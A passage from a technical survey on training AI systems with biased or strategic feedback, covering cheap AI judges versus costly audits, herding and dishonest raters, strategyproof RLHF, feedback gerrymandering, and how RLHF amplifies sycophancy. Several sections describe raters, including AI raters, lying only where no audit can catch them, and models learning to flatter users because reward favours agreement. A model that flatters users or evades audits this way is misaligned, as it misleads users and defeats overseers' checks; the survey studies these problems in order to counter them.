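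For each action, their algorithm (TACC) computes one upper limit on the true reward from the judge's ratings and another from the expensive checks. The limit from the judge includes an allowance for its bias. TACC uses the lower of the two limits and picks the action where this is highest. It then chooses the source of feedback:

1. If the random error in the judge's average is still above a threshold, ask the judge again.
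2. Otherwise, calculate how much a few more ratings would reduce the allowance for bias. If the reduction is large enough, keep asking the judge, but never spend more on these extra ratings for one action than a single expensive check would cost.
3. If neither applies, pay for the check.

Lu and colleagues tested TACC on four prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each rating from the weak judge used 1 unit of the budget and each check against the correct label used 500, so the budget of 128,000 units allowed at most 256 checks. They measured true regret, weighting each round by the units it used.

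| Method | Average regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TACC | 4,023 | 247 |
| Expensive checks only | 5,083 | 287 |
| Same as TACC, but without the extra judge ratings | 5,201 | 290 |
| Older rule that assumes a fixed judge error | 5,359 | 282 |

Two of the three methods that used the judge did no better than ignoring it, even though each of its ratings cost 1/500 as much as a check.

TACC's advantage also depends on information a developer may not have. Lu and colleagues simulated the judge's improvement with a formula and gave the algorithms a correct upper bound on the remaining error. In practice, a developer would have to get that bound from audits or other outside knowledge. The permanent part of the bias was also the same for all four prompts, so it could not change their ranking.

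### When to use the audits alone

An inexpensive judge is useful only if its scores vary with the truth. If it gives everything a high score, all the information has to come from the audits.

For judges between useless and perfect, the March version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* gives a formula for the lowest possible cost of a reliable choice. The cost is proportional to

(√(judge cost) × σ_F + √(audit cost) × σ_R)²

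where σ_F is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and σ_R is that of its errors. The formula assumes roughly normal distributions and errors that are unrelated to the scores. Under those assumptions, the cost relative to using audits alone depends only on the price ratio and on the correlation between judge scores and audit results.

| Correlation with audits | Cost relative to audits alone, if an audit costs 20 times as much | If it costs 100 times as much |
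|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 104% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 28% |

If an audit costs 20 times as much as a judgment from the judge, using the judge starts to save money when its correlation with the audits reaches about 0.43. A developer can estimate the correlation from the first hundred or so random audits, and drop the judge if it is clearly too low. The developer should estimate it separately for each option or subject.

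A useless judge can also make the estimate less precise if the developer simply adds an audit correction to its scores. Suppose the judge assigns 0 or 1 by coin toss, half of the answers are good and the developer audits 20% at random. The corrected estimate then has 80% more variance than the plain average of the audits. AAELI avoids this by learning from past audits how much weight to give the judge, and the November version of PP-LUCB can do the same. A useless judge then gets a weight near zero, and the result is about as precise as with audits alone.

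These methods estimate averages for a few fixed options. As with ESA, the argument for keeping a mediocre judge is stronger when there are too many possible answers to audit.

### Noisy, late and unrepresentative audits

Random errors by auditors mean that the developer needs more audits, and they also make the judge look less useful than it is. For example, if the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the auditors' noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only 0.6 with the audits. At a price ratio of 20, it would reduce costs by just 13%. If auditors share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, the methods in this section will treat that bias as the truth.

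Human audits may also arrive days after the judge's scores. Ao and colleagues therefore widen the confidence interval to allow for the worst possible result of every pending audit. The added margin is the number of pending audits divided by the product of the minimum audit probability and the number of cases judged so far. With 1,000 cases judged, a minimum audit probability of 10% and 20 audits pending, the margin is 0.2 in each direction. The guarantee holds even if reviewers finish the easy cases first, and the margin shrinks as more cases arrive, as long as reviewers keep up.

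Suppose reviewers can't keep up with audit requests. The developer judges 600 cases a day and requests audits for 10% of them, but the reviewers can finish only 50 of the 60. The backlog grows by 10 audits a day, so the added margin stays at about 0.17 however long the process runs. If the developer judged 500 cases a day, the reviewers could finish all 50 requested audits and the margin could disappear. In a simulated review queue, Ao and colleagues also found that congestion reduced the evidence available for choosing.

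Audit data is harder to correct when the audited answers weren't chosen at random. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) considers reviewers who mostly check fluent or important answers and leave weak ones unchecked. The developer then has many verified examples of good judgments by the AI judge and almost none of bad ones. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this, because the probability of an audit is unknown and may be zero for weak answers.

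Their method, PUAudit, compares the unchecked judgments with the verified ones. For each pair of answers, it subtracts a reward model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, giving a direction that represents the supposed improvement. It then matches a chosen fraction of the unchecked directions to the verified ones, minimizing the total distance between them. It reverses judgments with little or no match. Zhang and colleagues report better agreement with human preferences and less sensitivity to features such as length.

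The theory behind PUAudit assumes that genuine improvements point in similar directions and that the judge's mistakes do not. Sycophancy could violate this assumption. If the reward model has learned to favor flattery, it may represent a more flattering answer in much the same way as a better one. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the verified examples, since they include no cases where the judge was wrong.

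A developer can get some evidence of a judge's reliability by checking a small random sample of its judgments. If 59 randomly chosen judgments are all correct, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 5%. Hand-picked judgments would not justify that conclusion, even if thousands of them were correct.

The sample also goes out of date when the developer trains a model on the judge's scores. AAELI's guarantee assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, but training changes the model's answers, often toward ones the judge overrates. The judge's error rate may then be much higher than it was in the old sample, so the developer needs new random audits after each substantial round of training.

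## Raters who copy one another or adapt to the learner

The methods so far treat each rater's bias as fixed. Real raters may see earlier ratings and shift their own to match, or notice that some scores reduce their influence and change how they rate. When this happens, more ratings don't necessarily bring the learner closer to the truth, and an audit may catch only the raters who fail to adapt.

### Following the average so far

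Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, study a website that chooses what to show each visitor and learns only from likes and dislikes. They cite an experiment in which forum posts attracted more upvotes if the site gave them an artificial one at the start. In their model, an action of quality θ gives a visitor a good experience with probability θ. The visitor then leaves a positive or negative rating that depends on the action's quality and on earlier ratings.

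In the first model, ratings are pulled toward ρ, the share of positive ratings so far. Suppose the chance of a positive rating is 0.2θ + 0.8ρ, where θ is the true quality. After t ratings, the next one moves ρ by 0.2 × (θ − ρ)/(t + 1) on average. ρ therefore tends to rise when it is below θ and fall when it is above, so it settles at θ. Herding of this kind only slows learning, but severely. Halving the error takes about 32 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many when ratings are independent.

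Under other kinds of herding, an action's average rating converges to a value other than its true quality. If the chance of a positive rating is 0.6θ + 0.4ρ², actions with qualities of 0.9 and 0.2 end up with averages of about 0.79 and 0.13. A learner that knows the formula can estimate an action's quality by finding the value at which the observed average would stay constant. Tang and Ho's algorithm, Avg-UCB, does this and adds an exploration bonus, as UCB does. The bonus shrinks more slowly when herding is strong, because the averages converge more slowly. The algorithm achieves sublinear true regret.

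This guarantee has two main conditions. The learner must know the formula for its population of visitors, which Tang and Ho suggest estimating through market research or behavioral experiments. The pull must also be limited, so that raising the average by some amount raises the chance of a positive rating by less than that amount. Under the second condition, the better action's average always settles higher, so even a plain average eventually ranks the actions correctly, and the learner needs the formula mainly to work out how long to wait.

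If the pull is stronger, the average rating for the same action can settle at any of several values, and lucky early ratings could leave a worse action permanently rated above a better one. The formula would still give the true quality once the average had settled, but Tang and Ho have no general bound on how long that takes.

### When the number of ratings matters too

People may trust an average more when it comes from 1,000 ratings than from five. In Tang and Ho's second model, visitors treat earlier ratings as evidence and give their own experience the weight of m ratings. After n ratings, the chance of a positive one is

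(mθ + nρ) / (m + n)

If m is 10, a visitor's own experience counts for half of the rating after 10 earlier ratings and for 1% after 990. Chance variation in the early ratings therefore has a permanent effect on the average. Tang and Ho prove that the average still converges, but to a random value from a beta distribution with mean θ. If m is 10 and two actions have qualities 0.6 and 0.5, the worse action ends up with the higher average 32% of the time.

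No algorithm can correct this using the ratings alone. They have the same distribution as independent ratings of an action whose quality was drawn at random from that beta distribution. Infinitely many ratings would reveal only the drawn quality, which could have come from a true quality of either 0.5 or 0.6. Tang and Ho's proof instead uses Fisher information, which measures how much the data can reveal about an unknown number. The information in the nth rating shrinks roughly like 1/n², so the total stays finite. For an action of quality 0.5 with m at 10, infinitely many ratings provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

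By the theorem, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this model. As with the impossibility theorem for biased raters, an algorithm could still succeed by luck.

Tang and Ho propose hiding the earlier ratings from some visitors, assuming that those visitors will then rate by their own experience. If a site with a million visitors hides the ratings from the first 1,000 and divides those visitors equally between the two actions in the example, the chance of ranking the actions wrongly falls from 32% to less than 0.1%.

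A developer who employs raters can easily hide each rater's scores from the others. Earlier results are harder to hide when people already know them. Tang and Ho give the example of police officers who stop more people in an area because earlier reports show more crime there. Hiding scores also doesn't remove biases that raters share before they start, such as a preference for agreement.

### Lying just enough to keep influence

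Raters can also react to the learner. ESA lowers a rater's trust weight according to how far their scores differ from the audits, so a dishonest rater who wants to stay influential has a reason to tell smaller lies. Ghasemi and Crowley prove a limit on how much such a rater can lie.

1. A rater who always reports the true reward misses the audits by σ on average, because only the audit is wrong.
2. Suppose a dishonest rater's scores differ from the true reward by δ on average. On any audit, the score misses the result by at least the size of the lie minus the size of the audit's error. The average miss is therefore at least δ − σ.
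3. To keep up with the honest rater, the dishonest one must have an average miss of no more than σ.
4. So δ − σ can be at most σ, and δ can be at most 2σ.

Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that a rater who stays within this limit is effectively no longer adversarial. But if σ is 0.5, the limit is 1.0, and raters who hold nearly all the weight could overrate the worse action by 1.0 and make it look better whenever the true rewards differ by less than that. The limit also applies only to the average, so it would allow a rater to lie by 20 on 5% of rounds.

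However, the theorem shows only that raters above the limit lose influence, not that raters below it keep theirs. The table assumes normally distributed audit errors with an average size of 0.5.

| Rater | Average bias | Average miss on audits |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly right | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overrates everything by 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| Lies by 20 on a random 5% of rounds | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Tells the truth only in audited cases | Any size | 0.50 |
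| Honest, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Overrates everything by 0.48, with no noise | 0.48 | 0.64 |

If the audits are random, ESA would remove both raters with an average bias of 1.0, although the theorem permits them. At an audit rate of 0.1, ESA would take about 200 rounds to catch the rater who lies occasionally, and that rater would have told about ten very large lies by then.

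The theorem assumes that audit errors average out to zero. If raters also can't predict those errors, the limit can be halved. For a lie of any given size, the average miss is then at least as large as the lie, so a rater whose average miss is σ can have an average bias of at most σ.

Noise in the honest raters' scores has the opposite effect. The proof compares the liar with a rater who makes no errors, but real people make them. In the table, a biased rater with no noise and a bias of 0.48 does as well on the audits as an honest person with noise of 0.5. The same would be true if the biased rater overrated some actions and underrated others, which could change the actions' ranking. AI raters tend to be consistent but biased, so ESA could trust them as much as it trusts honest people.

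Raters are most dangerous when they can tell which cases the learner audits, such as the lava in the gridworld experiment, and lie only about the rest. A developer can make this harder by collecting all the scores before deciding whether to audit, and by giving every kind of case some chance of an audit.

### Testing the claim of a truthful equilibrium

Ghasemi and Crowley call the result of this pressure a "Truthful Nash Equilibrium". In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy, so whether honesty is an equilibrium depends on what the raters want.

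In the bandit experiment, the adversaries adjusted the size of their bias to maximize their own trust weight, and the bias fell to nearly zero. This is almost inevitable, since the weight depends only on the audits and honest scores usually match the audits best. An adversary who wants the learner to choose a bad action would instead value trust only as a means of misleading the learner later.

Suppose eight of ten raters behave honestly for a long time and then start to underrate action A by 0.4 and overrate action B by 0.8. The true rewards are again 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. If the learner weights all ten raters equally when the eight change their behavior, six audits of A are enough for it to rank A above B again, which takes about 60 rounds at an audit rate of 0.1. That may be too long if one bad decision does lasting harm. The attack could mislead a learner that relies on recent ratings,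 but it would barely affect one that averages thousands of earlier ratings.

Ghasemi and Crowley also say that adversaries become truthful to regain influence, but ESA gives them little chance of regaining it. Once a former liar starts telling the truth, their ratings differ from the audit results by about as much as the honest raters' do. Everyone's weights then shrink at about the same rate, so the former liar's share barely changes. A rater who has lost nearly all influence therefore has little to gain from honesty. The developer could gradually discount old audits so that reformed raters can recover, but this would also help raters who alternate between honesty and lies.

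In another experiment, bias spread from rater to rater through a scale-free network, in which a few raters have many connections and most have few. Each biased rater had some chance of passing the bias to its neighbors. After 40,000 rounds, ESA had reduced the affected raters' weights to nearly zero and shifted weight to the few who were still truthful. The method can therefore cope with errors that spread, as long as some truthful raters remain.

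Honest raters' weights can drift apart by chance, which can slow this process. With noise of 0.3, η at 0.5 and an audit rate of 0.1, one honest rater could have thousands of times the weight of another after 40,000 rounds. If the bias then reached the favored rater, ESA would need about 16 audits to shift most of the weight to the other rater when their errors differ by 1, and about 80 when they differ by 0.2.

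### Error measures that reward honesty

Even raters who care only about how much weight the learner gives them may have a reason to lie, depending on how the learner measures their errors. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who predict yes-or-no events and want to maximize their credibility. Suppose a rater believes that an answer has a 70% chance of passing an audit, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

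| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the rater does best by reporting 1.0. ESA uses absolute error, so pass-or-fail audits give honest raters a reason to exaggerate. Raters who think most answers will pass would start to behave like those who praise everything. Audits on a continuous scale don't have this problem if their errors are symmetric around the true reward.

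The developer can't always solve this problem by changing how the weights are updated. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret per round shrinks to zero when the forecasters are selfish and both their predictions and the learner's are judged by absolute error. Standard algorithms can guarantee this when the forecasters are honest. Using squared error instead avoids the difficulty with selfish forecasters.

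But squared error is not enough to stop raters from exaggerating if the learner keeps ESA's exponential formula, as Hao and Duan (2026) show in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. The exaggeration is small when η is small. A rater who believes 0.7 and wants to maximize their expected weight after the next audit would report about 0.75 if η is 0.5, and 0.93 if η is 2.

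Hao and Duan remove it by multiplying each rater's weight by 1 − α × squared error, where α is a small constant. The expected squared error equals (report − belief)² plus an amount the rater can't change, so a rater maximizes their expected weight by reporting honestly. They also prove that, over T rounds with N raters, the total squared error of the weighted prediction exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3 × √(T × ln N / 2). For ten raters and 5,000 rounds, this limit is about 228.

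Dawid-Skene has a worse incentive problem because it scores raters by how well they agree with the others. If nine raters approve an answer, the tenth will look less reliable for rejecting it, even when the rejection is correct. Hao and Duan prove that a rater who wants more weight in the results can gain by siding with the majority. A consensus method can therefore make honest raters sycophantic, in addition to missing those who already were.

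Their own rule requires the correct answer to every question in every round. They designed it for questions that sensors can settle later, such as whether a road was congested. Checking only a random subset of questions would preserve the incentive to report honestly, since honesty is still best whenever a check takes place, but learning would be slower. If the checks are wrong with probability ε, a rater's best report differs from their belief by at most ε, and the average regret per round rises by up to 2ε.

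### Raters who care about the result

A rater may care more about how the trained model behaves than about how much weight their feedback gets. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that ordinary preference learning can encourage misreporting because it works much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins.

Suppose five raters rank answers A, B and C. Three prefer B, then A, then C, and two prefer A, then B, then C. Across all raters' pairwise comparisons, B wins eight, A wins seven and C wins none. If the two who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B wins only six and A comes first with seven.

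*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* looks for learning methods that remove raters' incentive to misreport. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper measures success by welfare, the average of all the raters' own rewards.

Any method that fully protects against strategic raters (a strategyproof method) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare with k raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof treats learning as a vote and applies a classic voting theorem. A strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can be terrible for nearly everyone.

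The paper therefore proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof and needs an extra assumption. It describes each answer by d numerical features and assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of these features.

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable medians that the margins of error allow.

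Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five raters assign weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 to a feature. The mean is 0.12 and the median is 0.1. If the last rater claims a weight of 5, the mean rises to 0.94 but the median stays at 0.1. This rater could change the median only by reporting less than 0.1, which would move it further from 0.9.

The argument holds only if a policy can change each feature independently of the others. If longer answers are always more detailed, for example, a rater could exaggerate how much they like length to get more detail. The method's guarantee does not cover such cases, which are probably common in language models.

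With n comparisons per rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), times a factor that is larger when the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. With 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.1. The loss in welfare is at most about √(d/k) + k × √(d/n), leaving out constants, logarithms and a similar coverage factor. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from errors in estimating the raters' weights.

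For 10 features, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 1,000 raters. Reducing the second to 0.1 as well takes a billion comparisons from each of those raters. The method may do better in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee accuracy with a realistic amount of data. The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as the pool grows. If 60% of raters give a feature no weight and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4 however many raters there are.

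More importantly for a developer worried about sycophancy, strategyproof methods target what the raters want, not a true reward that they may misjudge. If eight of ten raters sincerely prefer flattering answers, they have no reason to misreport, and a strategyproof method would help the learner flatter them. Such a method can stop raters from lying about their preferences, but the developer still needs audits or other evidence to find out whether those preferences match the intended objective.

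### Honest raters and a strategic organizer

Whoever assigns items to raters can also steer the result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated an organizer who uses people's past ratings of similar items to decide who rates what. Everyone rates honestly, and the organizer doesn't change how many items each person rates or how many people rate each item.

In one test on the safety of chatbot answers, a model trained on ordinary assignments marked 15.6% of new answers as unsafe. When the organizer chose assignments to raise that share, the model marked 72.4% as unsafe. In a second split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. On ratings of road hazards in videos, the organizer could move the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

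Auditing individual raters would not reveal a problem, because each of them reports what they really think. Liu and colleagues instead limited the organizer's choices by fixing half of the road-hazard assignments in advance, using a rule that ignored past ratings. This reduced the gap between models pushed up and models pushed down from 7.0 points to 2.8, with the same number of ratings.

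## Correcting ratings when nothing can be verified

The quality of some answers, such as advice about a family argument, cannot be verified, and other answers are impractical to check. In these cases, a developer can assume that the bias takes a particular form, such as a preference for agreement, and remove it from the reward. Alternatively, the developer can ask raters a further question, usually how they expect other raters to answer, and assume that their predictions are informative.

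### How training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia assume that the bias is a preference for agreement. They study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide a model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. A higher optimization strength, β, means a smaller penalty for drifting from the base model, the model before this training. If training finds the exact optimum, it multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

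Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. For any prompt, their theorem gives

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

with the covariance and the average both taken over the base model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so training raises agreement exactly when agreement and exponentiated reward are positively correlated under the base model. In other words, the average of e^(βr) must be higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones.

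Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, every correcting answer earns 0, and the base model agrees half the time. At a strength of 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or 2.72, so the agreement rate rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. At a strength of 3, the factor is 20.1 and the rate is 95%. The table also includes two other base models, and its last column shows the effect of subtracting 1 from the reward for agreeing.

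| Base model agrees | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 | Either strength, with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 90% |

Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the base model is confident of its answer. The first row shows that the model must be very confident for this to happen if optimization is strong.

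Real rewards also vary within each group, and the exponential gives most weight to the highest ones. Suppose one correcting answer in twenty is excellent and earns 3, while the others still earn 0. Agreement then rises from 50% to 58% at an optimization strength of 1 but falls to 5% at a strength of 3. The opposite can happen if a few flattering answers earn very high rewards. The difference in average reward between the two groups therefore predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak.

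A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model on it, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method, but only the ranking of the rewards matters here. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, even slightly, a model that agrees 10% of the time will agree 81% of the time when the developer keeps the best of 16 answers.

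### From rater bias to learned reward

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the difference in reward between two answers equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 73% of the time, the difference is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, as in the example. At a strength of 3, raters' 73% preference for agreement becomes a 95% rate of agreement.

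Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create this gap. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of preferring agreement across these pairs. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees a gap in favor of agreement only if the raters' bias outweighs the model's error. For example, if all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 5 points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.56, equivalent to a steady 64% preference for agreement.

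Averaging log-odds gives heavy weight to rare but strong preferences. Suppose raters choose agreeing answers 60% of the time, except for the one in ten that are dangerous, which they choose only 1% of the time. They favor agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.09. Judging by this average, training should reduce agreement, but it does so only at strengths (β) below about 0.1. At a strength of 1, agreement rises from 50% to 57%, because training almost eliminates the dangerous answers and favors the other agreeing ones. A developer forecasting the effect of training should therefore compare the averages of e^(βr) at the planned strength.

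Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as when users click thumbs-up, because that person shares any mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this, but a developer could by having both the users and independent raters rate the same answers.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

To stop training from raising agreement, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

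penalty = (1/β) × log(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the worked example, the penalty is 1 at either strength, which brings the agreement rate back to 50%. Among all models that agree no more often than the base model, the penalized model is closest to the one ordinary training would produce. The penalty lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so training can still favor clearer or more detailed answers among both agreeing and non-agreeing answers.

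The penalty does not remove agreement already present in the base model, so a model that agrees with 90% of false beliefs before training still does so afterward. This matters because a model can be sycophantic before reinforcement learning begins, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude 2.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average agreement rate from rising. Agreement can still rise on individual prompts. Suppose agreeing with the user earns 2 more reward than correcting them on half of the prompts and the same reward on the rest, and the base model agrees half the time on both. At an optimization strength of 1, a penalty of 1 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 73% on the first half and falls to 27% on the second.

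The method also needs to detect agreement and false beliefs. Detecting false beliefs is harder because it usually requires knowing the truth, which the developer was trying to do without. Penalizing all agreement instead would make the model worse when users are right. If the base model agrees with correct users 90% of the time and the reward before the penalty is the same whether or not it agrees, a penalty of 1 at a strength of 3 cuts that rate to 31%.

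A detector of agreement could be an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. With any of these, training will favor the agreeing answers that the detector misses. If the detector in the worked example misses one agreeing answer in five, the model agrees 83% of the time at a strength of 3, despite the penalty. The detector is likely to miss subtler flattery, such as accepting the user's framing without endorsing it.

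Shapira and colleagues analyze the penalty only in theory, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when the researchers picked the best of several answers. The penalty also targets only one kind of bias. The excessive reassurance that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect from stressed raters, for instance, would need its own detector and penalty.

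### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using questions from public datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The simulated user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

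They then sampled ordinary answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers increased the agreement rate on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and reduced it on the others. A version of this second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than the version it started from.

The 30 to 40% figure may partly reflect style. To get enough answers of each kind, the researchers instructed a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and they did not control for differences in length or tone. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one asking for the model's favorite color and suggesting blue. The second test is more convincing because it used answers written without those instructions, and the measured gaps still predicted which way agreement would move.

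### Asking raters what others will say

A developer who can't describe the bias can ask raters for more information. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that receives more votes than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outvoted. "Yes" won, but it got a smaller share of the vote than people had predicted, so the rule gave "no", which is correct.

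The next table applies their idealized model of this question, and of a similar one about Columbia and South Carolina, to 30 people.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for yes | 20 of 30 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
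| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, so any method that uses only those must give both the same answer and get one wrong. The predictions distinguish the two questions, somewhat as reports from other states did in Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted rewards.

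The model assumes that people know how the vote would split if each answer were true, but not which answer is true. For Philadelphia, "yes" would get 67% of the votes if it were wrong and 95% if it were right. People are unsure which is the case, so they predict a share between the two. The actual share is 67%, which is below every prediction. With enough ideal respondents, the rule always finds the answer that the available evidence best supports. It can't help if nobody in the group has the relevant evidence.

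Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predicted splits were close to even and so gave the rule little information.

The art questions show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter, even when everyone answers honestly. Professionals knew that most art is inexpensive, so each of them tended to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. A vote counts this shared background knowledge again with each voter, and the rule can use the predictions to discount it.

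Asking for confidence instead of predictions has also worked poorly with AI models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) sampled repeated answers from eight models on five benchmarks and tried seven ways of weighting them by confidence. None significantly improved on a plain majority vote.

### When raters flatter on purpose

Suppose 100 raters judge a user's claim, and claims are true half the time. Each rater's private opinion is right 90% of the time, but 60 raters approve every claim to please the user, while the other 40 answer honestly. A false claim gets 64 approvals on average, 60 from the flatterers and four from honest raters who are mistaken, compared with 96 for a true claim.

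| How raters predict the vote | Average predicted approval | Actual approval | The rule's verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone allows for the flatterers | 70% | 64% | False (correct) |
| Nobody allows for the flatterers | 24% | 64% | True (wrong) |
| Honest raters allow for them, but all the flatterers predict 50% | 58% | 64% | True (wrong) |

The rule can therefore reach the right answer even when most raters flatter, if raters expect the flattery. The 60 automatic approvals then raise the predicted vote as much as the actual vote, so the honest raters decide the result. If raters don't expect the flattery, it makes the false claim look surprisingly popular.

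In the last row, the flatterers win by coordinating their predictions, and any prediction below about 60% is enough. Raters who predict 50% because they find the question difficult would have the same effect. Prelec and colleagues expect such guesses to move the result toward the majority opinion, and warn that people might deliberately predict too few votes for the answer they want to win.

A developer can detect some of this without knowing any correct answers, by comparing average predicted and actual approval across many claims. In the example, where half the claims are true, actual approval averages 80%. Predictions average 80% in the first case, 50% in the second and 62% in the third. This check would miss flatterers who predict accurately on most claims and underpredict only on the few they care about.

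### Scores that reward surprising answers

Instead of choosing one answer for the group, a developer can score each rater. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, is a peer-prediction score, meaning that it judges each person's report against other people's reports instead of a known truth:

score = log(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) + accuracy of your prediction

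The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The accuracy term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. In the Philadelphia example, each "no" voter scores 0.61 and each "yes" voter scores −0.31. If the group is large and shares the same background beliefs, no member can expect to gain by lying when the others answer honestly.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses this score as a training reward. For each true-or-false question, a model writes 64 answers under pressure from a user, each with a prediction of how people would answer. The score treats the 64 answers as the group, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In tests on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterward. Accuracy under pressure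 rose from 80% to 93%.

The method did not significantly improve Llama, Qwen or Gemma models on the same test. A Phi-3 model improved on one version of the test, but later in training it began giving the same answer with and without the user's opinion, so the researchers used correct answers to choose an earlier checkpoint by hand. Training on examples with known answers reduced the influence of the user's opinion on SmolLM3 to 1% and took about one-eightieth as much computation. The score is therefore mainly useful when a developer has plenty of computing power but no known answers to train on.

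It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as rewarding the full score, even though the accuracy part of the score doesn't depend on the model's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis can't explain this.

Under their theory, flattery can still survive in several ways. The score rewards flattering answers when predictions don't yet account for them. In the second row of the flattery table, for example, the first term of the score is 1.12 for approving the false claim and −0.67 for rejecting it. If all 64 answers flatter the user and predict unanimity, every score is zero, so training doesn't correct the flattery. A group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe also scores as well as an honest one. Human raters who flatter out of kindness may also not mind losing a small payment.

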